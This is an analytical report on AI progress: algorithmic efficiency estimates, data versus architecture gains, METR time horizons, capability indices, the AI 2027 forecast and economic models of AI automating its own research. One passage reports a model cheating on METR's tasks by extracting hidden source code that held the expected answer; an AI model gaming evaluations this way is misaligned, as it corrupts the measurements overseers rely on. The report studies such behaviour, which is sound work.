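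Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year as compute grows, but they remain only twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to argue that the eight-month halving time found in 2024 is mostly an artefact of the method. A commenter replied that the method might avoid this mistake because the data include models of different sizes from every year since 2018. If later models were no better than earlier ones at equal compute, the equation should show no progress. This is right in principle, but the commenter added that newer models also tend to be larger, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The 2024 study doesn't settle the matter either, because equations whose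 slopes could change over time predicted model performance almost as well as the one Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues chose.

### Counting the same growth twice

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 1.9-fold a year (5^0.39) because training runs are getting larger. If the threefold estimate includes this effect, all other algorithmic improvements contribute only a factor of 1.6.

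The 15-fold figure still correctly measures how much more compute LSTMs would need to match each year's models, but companies no longer train LSTMs. Relative to the transformers they already have, effective compute grows by 5 × 1.6, or eightfold a year. Over five years, 15-fold annual growth compounds to about 760,000-fold, and eightfold growth to about 33,000-fold.

The difference matters most if compute stops growing. A forecaster who treats the two rates as independent will expect algorithms to keep improving threefold a year. In this example they would improve only 1.6-fold, because the other 1.9-fold came from larger training runs. Forethought made a similar comparison using an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold when compute grew as it actually did, but only 155-fold for training runs held at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of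 the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so repeating that gain would require another change of that size.

Algorithmic progress has helped small training runs much less than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at 10^16 FLOP could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

Gains can also be counted twice when engineers adapt software to new chips. In an example from Byrnes, a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the larger system spends more time moving data. Its engineers then get the figure back to 60%. They may well describe this as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but the added computing power has already been counted, and the company uses the same fraction of it as before. Similarly, when engineers learn to train with the shorter numbers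 that a new chip supports, the saving can appear both in the chip's speed and in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei's guess of fourfold progress a year includes gains like these, though this is speculation because Amodei did not list what he counted. But reported figures do suggest that software has mostly kept pace with larger systems. A commenter, who drafted the reply with an AI model, listed published training runs from 2019 to 2025 that used between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak speed, with no clear upward trend.

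### Byrnes's accounting and the nanochat example

Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training at most about ten times as efficient since 2018, a gain of roughly 30% a year. He allows for up to a threefold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5-fold from the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and about twofold from tricks they left out. He treats methods for handling long texts separately because he doesn't know how to quantify them. He also leaves out reasoning training, which he considers important but hard to express as a saving in compute.

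He checks this against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy put the cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000 and the cost of training nanochat at $73, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes suggests how the saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
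| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software that makes better use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| Product | 600 |

These factors are a non-specialist's guess. Byrnes says that he has never trained a language model, and that he wrote the essay quickly and did not check the breakdown in detail. Only the total and the hardware factor are based on published figures. He chose the others to show that the total is compatible with slow progress in learning algorithms, and other combinations would fit just as well.

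The example is still useful because the 600-fold saving is in dollars. The cost halved every nine months, which looks similar to the eight-month halving time for training compute. But removing the sixfold gain from hardware leaves a 100-fold saving, or 1.9-fold a year. If Byrnes's guesses are right, learning algorithms account for only 1.26-fold a year.

One commenter thought Byrnes relied too heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, who tested only a handful of changes. The commenter listed more than a dozen newer techniques from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. A member of the Gundlach team replied that these techniques were important but outside the paper's scope, which ends in mid-2023. The paper therefore can't show whether algorithmic progress has accelerated since then.

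### Better data

Byrnes's largest factor is data, and Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data produced most of the recent gains. Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. Qwen3 performs far better, although the two models have almost the same architecture and training method. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. Millidge guesses that Llama 2 would do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

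Millidge also points to AI laboratories' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from these laboratories as far as he could tell. He presents all this as an informed impression from working in the field. To test it directly, he proposes training an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more.

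Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 (GPT-2 through OLMo-2) with public text datasets from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data brought a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain.

Multiplying the two gains gives 44-fold, but Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years. As with the parts of the transformer, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total.

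The benchmarks also affect how much the choice of training data seems to matter. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older collection used for GPT-2, which contained web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Much of the Pile is probably little help with simple multiple-choice questions in English. A benchmark on law or programming might have reversed the result.

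Patel and Han warn that the data gains could shrink at commercial scale. Small models have little capacity to spare, so removing bad text helps them a lot. Bad text harms large models less, and strict filtering may leave so little text that they have to train on it dozens of times. Some changes to model design, in contrast, matter mainly because they keep very large training runs from failing, and small experiments hardly show that benefit.

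These results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest architectural gain. They also used benchmarks, on which better data could improve the results. Gundlach and colleagues trained and tested every model on the same collection of text, so better data could not affect theirs.

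Readers of Millidge's essay argued about this distinction in the LessWrong discussion *we run out of data in 2028-2031*. One cited the Gundlach paper in support of Millidge, and others objected that its results account for most of the historical gain without any improvement in data. A co-author of the paper also cautioned against concluding that data mattered little. The study measures loss, and the relationship between loss and performance on useful tasks is poorly understood, so it cannot show how much data has contributed to what models can do.

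The boundary between data and algorithms isn't always clear. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned entirely from games it played against itself. Its training data came from a better algorithm, so it makes little sense to attribute its gains to only one of the two.

In its review, Epoch AI finds both data and scale important but doubts that either explains everything. The strongest case for data is distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of a larger model called BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. This apparent 33-fold gain leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found rapid progress.

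Scale-dependent improvements can't explain all of the measured gains either. They can only produce growing gains while training compute grows, yet Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute. It considers better data the likelier explanation for that period. It is uncertain whether data can keep producing gains. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and selecting from it more carefully can produce only limited gains. Further progress would have to come from new sources, such as paid experts or model-generated text, and their experiment tested neither.

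## Are AI capabilities growing faster than exponentially?

AI capabilities have grown faster since about 2024 than before. It is much less clear whether the growth rate is still rising, as a double exponential requires. Most of the evidence comes from METR's time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

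### How METR measures time horizons

METR's current test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can mark automatically. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks without a usable human time, it relies on an expert's estimate. It then runs each AI model on the tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

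log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. The model's ability is α, and β determines how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, or 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon, at which the model succeeds four times out of five, is always shorter. When Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, they found a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time.

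A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and it doesn't mean the model can do any job that takes a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, and someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

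### Shrinking doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, repeated the calculation with more tasks and newer models. The doubling time is shorter when the calculation starts later:

| Models included | Original suite | New suite |
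|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using old scores before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so growth between them looks steeper. METR considers the new suite better, but thinks its tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

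Later estimates are closer to four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from Anthropic, gives roughly four months. If growth had kept accelerating, these estimates should have been shorter than 89 days. But the comparison is rough, because the choice of models and success rate affects the result, and METR corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates in March 2026.

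The doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. However, if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, its times for those tasks are too short, and the newest models have improved faster than the chart shows.

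### A single break or a continuing acceleration

The falling doubling times in the table fit a smooth acceleration, but a single change of pace in 2024 would also produce them. A calculation that starts in 2019 averages several slow years with two fast ones. Starting in 2023 leaves out most of the slow years, and starting in 2024 leaves out all of them. If the pace changed only once, the doubling time would stop falling for start dates after the change, whereas under a double exponential it would keep falling with each later start date.

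The arrival of reasoning models is an obvious candidate for a break in the trend. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in late 2024. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI found clear acceleration in several measures of capability, apparently beginning with these models. It also warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because those tasks are harder to train on.

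METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. This is evidence against hyperbolic growth over the whole period, but the data covered little more than a year after the suspected break. METR doesn't mention testing two exponentials joined at a break, the form that did best on most of Nagy and colleagues' computing data.

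More recent data should have settled the question, but the two possibilities differ too little within the range METR can measure. Suppose the doubling time was 89 days at the start of 2025. After a single break it would stay there. In a double exponential where it shrinks by a third every year, it would be 59 days at the start of 2026 and 40 a year later. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Continuing from there gives:

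| | Single break | Double exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon reaches 16 hours | mid-April 2026 | late February 2026 |
| Horizon in November 2026 | about 90 hours | about 830 hours |

By November 2026 the two curves' predictions differ ninefold, a gap that would be easy to see. But METR warns that its current task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the curves reach that level only seven weeks apart. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, which fits both curves.

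The limit exists because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of them. Even Opus 4.5's horizon had an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. At a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon would take about six months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top, so the uncertainty about a single model is much larger than the seven-week gap.

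Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially. That fits a single break in the trend better than continuing acceleration, but a news summary is not enough to rule out a slight upward bend.

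### Whether every doubling is equally hard

The chart treats an increase from 3 to 30 minutes as equal to one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty for AI from which of 26 models completed it. Difficulty rose steadily with the time humans took across most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do two-minute tasks therefore needs little improvement to do half-hour ones.

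This may explain part of the speed-up in 2024. On METR's new suite, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes nine months later, a twelvefold rise that crossed most of the flat region. Opus 4.5, released another nine months later, had a horizon only 5.3 times as long. Steady improvement in underlying ability could produce this sudden jump followed by slower growth. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially. Three models are also too few to show how much of the jump came from the flat region.

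Starting the trend in 2024 also makes the growth look more exceptional than it would over a longer period, because it follows a pause. The March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 had almost identical horizons, 3.5 and 3.6 minutes.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues to place models and benchmarks on a common scale, so it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Epoch AI's later estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rate of growth since April 2024 therefore looks roughly constant.

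The index is logarithmic in effective compute, so a constant slope already represents exponential growth in that compute. If effective compute grew double-exponentially, the index would curve upwards.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. At the rate before April 2024, just under 8 points a year, it would double every 7.6 months. Both figures are close to METR's, but this is only partly independent confirmation because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

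Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that nobody has a scale on which each unit means the same amount of extra capability, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. Without such a scale, the shape of a capability curve depends partly on how the index's designers spaced its units. Stretching the upper part of the index could turn a straight line into an accelerating one without changing the order of the models. The objection is weaker when the units have a meaning of their own, as minutes of human work do, but the flat region in METR's data shows that even minutes don't measure difficulty evenly.

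Growth seems to have sped up again on Anthropic's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's finding that the company is improving its models about twice as fast draws on these scores. A double exponential would be expected to produce a second speedup so soon after the first, so this is the best evidence for one in the capability data.

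METR itself cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also thought the figure could be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it.

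The result also depends on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the public models' results but not those of the newer internal models. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company can catch up without the frontier accelerating, and Epoch AI's index shows no second break of similar size. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, scores have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate.

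### The AI 2027 curve

The best-known forecast of faster-than-exponential growth in capabilities is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the group has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group's timelines model allowed for either exponential or "superexponential" growth in time horizons. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

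This is hyperbolic growth, because the doubling time shrinks with every doubling instead of every year. If the first doubling takes a time D, infinitely many doublings take

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

and the horizon follows h(t) = K / (T − t)^6.6. With a first doubling of four months, it becomes infinite after 40 months. The starting horizon makes no difference to that date, so a model limited to one-second tasks would get there as soon as one that could already do a day's work. That is a serious weakness in a forecast meant to build on measured horizons.

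The group chose the curve because longer tasks may require fewer new skills per doubling. Someone who can manage a one-month project may need to learn little more to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks might involve a new kind of work. An infinite horizon is also less absurd than an infinitely fast chip, because a model that could do everything a human expert can do, however long it took, would have no task length at which its success rate fell to 50%. This implies that the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point before such a model exists, but not that the change has begun or that each doubling should take 10% less time.

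Nguyen and Fithian's results allow a partial test. If each doubling of task length required fewer new skills than the last, difficulty should rise more and more slowly with length. Difficulty levels off between 2 and 30 minutes, but then rises steadily again. The suite has few tasks longer than a working day, so the pattern could still change for projects that last weeks.

This curve is also indistinguishable from an exponential on METR's chart over a short period. Three doublings take 2.71D on the superexponential curve and 3D on the exponential, a difference of about five weeks if D is four months.

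Over a longer period, progress has been slower than forecast. In the discussion under tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a reader pointed out that on the superexponential line, the 80% horizon would reach 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5, released that August, had reached only 25 minutes. According to Naam, Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026, so the line was months too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the quantitative measures it had forecast advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace.

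The gap has since widened. Naam writes that the original fast scenario had models completing, by November 2026, tasks that take people months. He compares this with an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours, about one working week. Todd's estimate assumes that Anthropic's index still predicts time horizons beyond the range METR can measure.

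METR's report on Anthropic nevertheless led the AI Futures Project to update its timelines again that month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi calls the recent moves towards earlier dates "directionally correct", but disagrees with the group about 2027. He puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research that year at somewhat under 50%.

### Growth on real research tasks

Benchmarks tend to test work that a program can mark, so they may exaggerate how fast AI is improving at other work. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

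AI companies have also begun to publish how often their models succeed at their own researchers' tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's logistic curve, drawn through the two figures for each month, gives a rough idea of the change in time horizons:

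| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because the models improved most on the longer tasks. These estimates extrapolate a curve well beyond the two points that define it, but Naam also concludes that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. After allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he estimates that it is about 16 minutes, 1/33 of the length the ECI would predict.

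A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would not affect the growth rate. METR's human times come from newcomers, and an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster, which would explain much of the gap. A widening gap would mean that benchmarks overstate growth as well as ability. OpenAI's figures can't yet establish that the gap is widening, because researchers may have given the models harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

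## Could AI that does AI research make growth accelerate?

AI could accelerate its own progress if it took over the research that improves it and new ideas did not become harder to find too quickly. Economists use a model to weigh these two effects against each other. On current estimates, AI speeds up AI research, but probably not by enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips and researchers. Stronger feedback would usually make growth hyperbolic rather than double-exponential.

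### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain economic growth. For AI, it gives the growth rate of software efficiency, A, as

(dA/dt) / A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

R is research input and k is a constant. λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves.

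While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, R grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate then becomes k · A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. This ratio is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

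With β = 1, every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1). At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and at r = 0.8 each takes about 15% more. If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives:

| r | Second doubling | Sixth doubling | Eleventh doubling | Time for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 12 months | 24 months | 10.1 years |
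| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 2.9 years |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times add up to no more than 46 months, however many doublings there are. Efficiency follows A₀ / (1 − t/T)^5, where T is 46 months. This is hyperbolic growth, with the same general form as the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*.

A double exponential requires weaker feedback, with dA/dt proportional to A · ln A, much as in Kurzweil's second derivation. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), this could happen if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. But the range of conditions is narrow, and a little extra duplication or difficulty would make growth slower than double-exponential.

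Kurzweil's first derivation relied on a growing budget, and the standard model can reproduce that too. Suppose that the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by the computing power available to run them:

| | Fixed computing power | Exponentially growing computing power |
|---|---|---|
| r below 1 | Slower than exponential | Exponential |
| r exactly 1 | Exponential | Double exponential |
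| r above 1 | Hyperbolic | Reaches infinity even sooner |

There's no particular reason for r to be exactly 1, but if it were close to 1 and companies kept adding chips, growth could look double-exponential for several years.

### Evidence on the returns to research

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, so researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research.

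Chips have the longest record. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That increase is about four doublings of research effort over four decades, during which chip density doubled around 20 times. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which makes r about 5. Although ideas became harder to find, returns that high would be more than enough for acceleration if chips could replace the engineers who design them.

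For software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gathered estimates from several fields in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% range 0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 |
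| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is especially rough. It divides a 28% yearly improvement in the typical algorithm by 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. None of the figures is for language models, but a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for computer vision.

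Eth and Davidson put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4, partly because measures of efficiency leave out new capabilities. They lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world where the chip supply stops growing. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range is too wide to show whether software alone could sustain an acceleration.

Progress could be fast for a while even with r below 1. In one of their examples, r is 0.7 and software efficiency doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before (they set λ to 1 instead of β), but efficiency still increases about 30-fold within a year.

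### Compute bottlenecks

Most of these estimates measure research input by counting researchers, but AI researchers also need chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a review by economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments. If past progress depended on more chips as well as more people, adding AI researchers without adding chips will achieve less than the historical r suggests.

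How much extra AI labour speeds up research depends on how well labour can substitute for computing power. Suppose the two matter equally at first, and a company then gets 100 times as much AI labour but no more chips for experiments. If labour is a good substitute (an elasticity of substitution of 2), research input rises about 30-fold. If the two are complements (an elasticity of 0.5), research input almost doubles, and adding more AI labour would never take it past double.

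Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether computing power and labour are substitutes or complements, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They were substitutes in the baseline model, but complements when it was adjusted for the growing size of the leading AI systems. The second result makes sense if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading systems, because each experiment then needs more computing power as those systems grow. The data can't show which version of the model is right.

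*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes a middle course for technology in general, raising cognitive labour to the power 0.7 and physical inputs to the power 0.3 because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. If physical inputs stay fixed, r falls by 30%, and the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision becomes 0.98. AI developers spend much more of their money on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing a model. With an exponent of one third, the 1.4 becomes 0.47.

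Scale-dependent gains strengthen the objection, because they stop growing when training runs stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research input both roughly triple every year. If algorithmic efficiency would improve only 1.6-fold a year at fixed compute, as in the earlier example of double counting, the same calculation gives an r of 0.43.

There are good replies to the bottleneck objection. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. AI systems doing research could check experiments for mistakes before running them and stop unpromising ones early. They could also improve prompts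 and tools, which requires few large experiments.

These replies probably weaken the bottleneck argument without refuting it. Small experiments led to the error in Kaplan's rule, and an AI that could run only small experiments could make the same kind of mistake.

Cunningham and colleagues also reply to the argument from scale. Researchers may have developed methods suited to large training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve runs of the existing size, as academic laboratories already do. That's plausible, but nobody has tested it at a leading AI company.

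### The time needed to train each new model

Even with plenty of chips, training a better AI system can take months, and the new system can't help with research until it is trained. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an acceleration but not prevent it. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut training time to a third and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model.

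Training times would have to keep shrinking towards zero for growth to stay hyperbolic. Forethought's 2026 essay shows that growth can't reach infinity by a finite date if each cycle of the feedback loop takes at least some fixed time. If that minimum were three months, for example, there could be at most four generations of models a year, each with a finite improvement.

But a fixed delay could turn hyperbolic growth into a true double exponential. In the model with r = 1.2 and β = 1, the improvement from one generation to the next eventually becomes proportional to A^1.2, so the logarithm of A grows by about 20% every generation. This route to a double exponential is more promising than a perfectly balanced r, but it still requires r to be above 1 and AI to do essentially all the research.

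### How much research AI does now

People still do enough of the research to limit its pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two effects of better AI. Higher efficiency gets more AI labour from the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Research needs both kinds of task, so even a huge supply of AI programmers can't make up for a shortage of people to do the remaining work. At Anthropic, human review of code had become the new bottleneck by mid-2026, according to The Decoder.

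Anthropic has created an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude either collaborated with people or led in more than 90% of the measured work, and none reached AL5.

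These are Anthropic's own figures, drawn from Slack messages and other internal records. A rise from 1% to 26% doesn't mean that research became 26% faster, since AI may have taken over the easiest tasks or tasks that were not slowing research down.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI did not give the current share in the statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote, so it could still be small. The company's *Research acceleration* also describes an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. People still direct its work, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security.

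| Measurement | Result | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Research that Claude leads at Anthropic | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Self-reported by the company |
| Internal AI coding's share of research compute at OpenAI | 100-fold rise in six months | Self-reported by the company |
| Productivity gain from Claude at Anthropic | About fourfold | Self-reported by staff |
| Productivity gain among technical workers surveyed by METR | 1.4- to 2-fold | Self-reported by workers |
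| Anthropic's rate of AI progress compared with a year earlier | About 2 times (1.3–3) | METR's assessment, partly from internal data |

Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's later estimate doesn't necessarily contradict this, because its range extends down to 1.3. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, mostly from benchmarks, may not reflect how much real research AI has automated. Among other measures, it proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, which should rise if computing power is replacing staff.

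### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback would have to be. In their model, better algorithms raise AI capability, capability raises research productivity, and research produces better algorithms. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the strengths of these three links, and if it is above 1, progress can accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power.

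The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows 2.7-fold. If r is 1, each additional point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, the team compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087). That puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56, so the team concludes that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration.

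A loop of that strength could still make AI progress much faster. In their model, feedback of strength s eventually multiplies the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 1/(1 − s), if the other research inputs keep growing at the same rate and training compute stays fixed. With s at 0.56, the growth rate would eventually be 2.3 times as high. Growth would speed up for a while and then settle into a faster exponential. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed would fit this pattern, although METR measured capabilities, not algorithmic efficiency.

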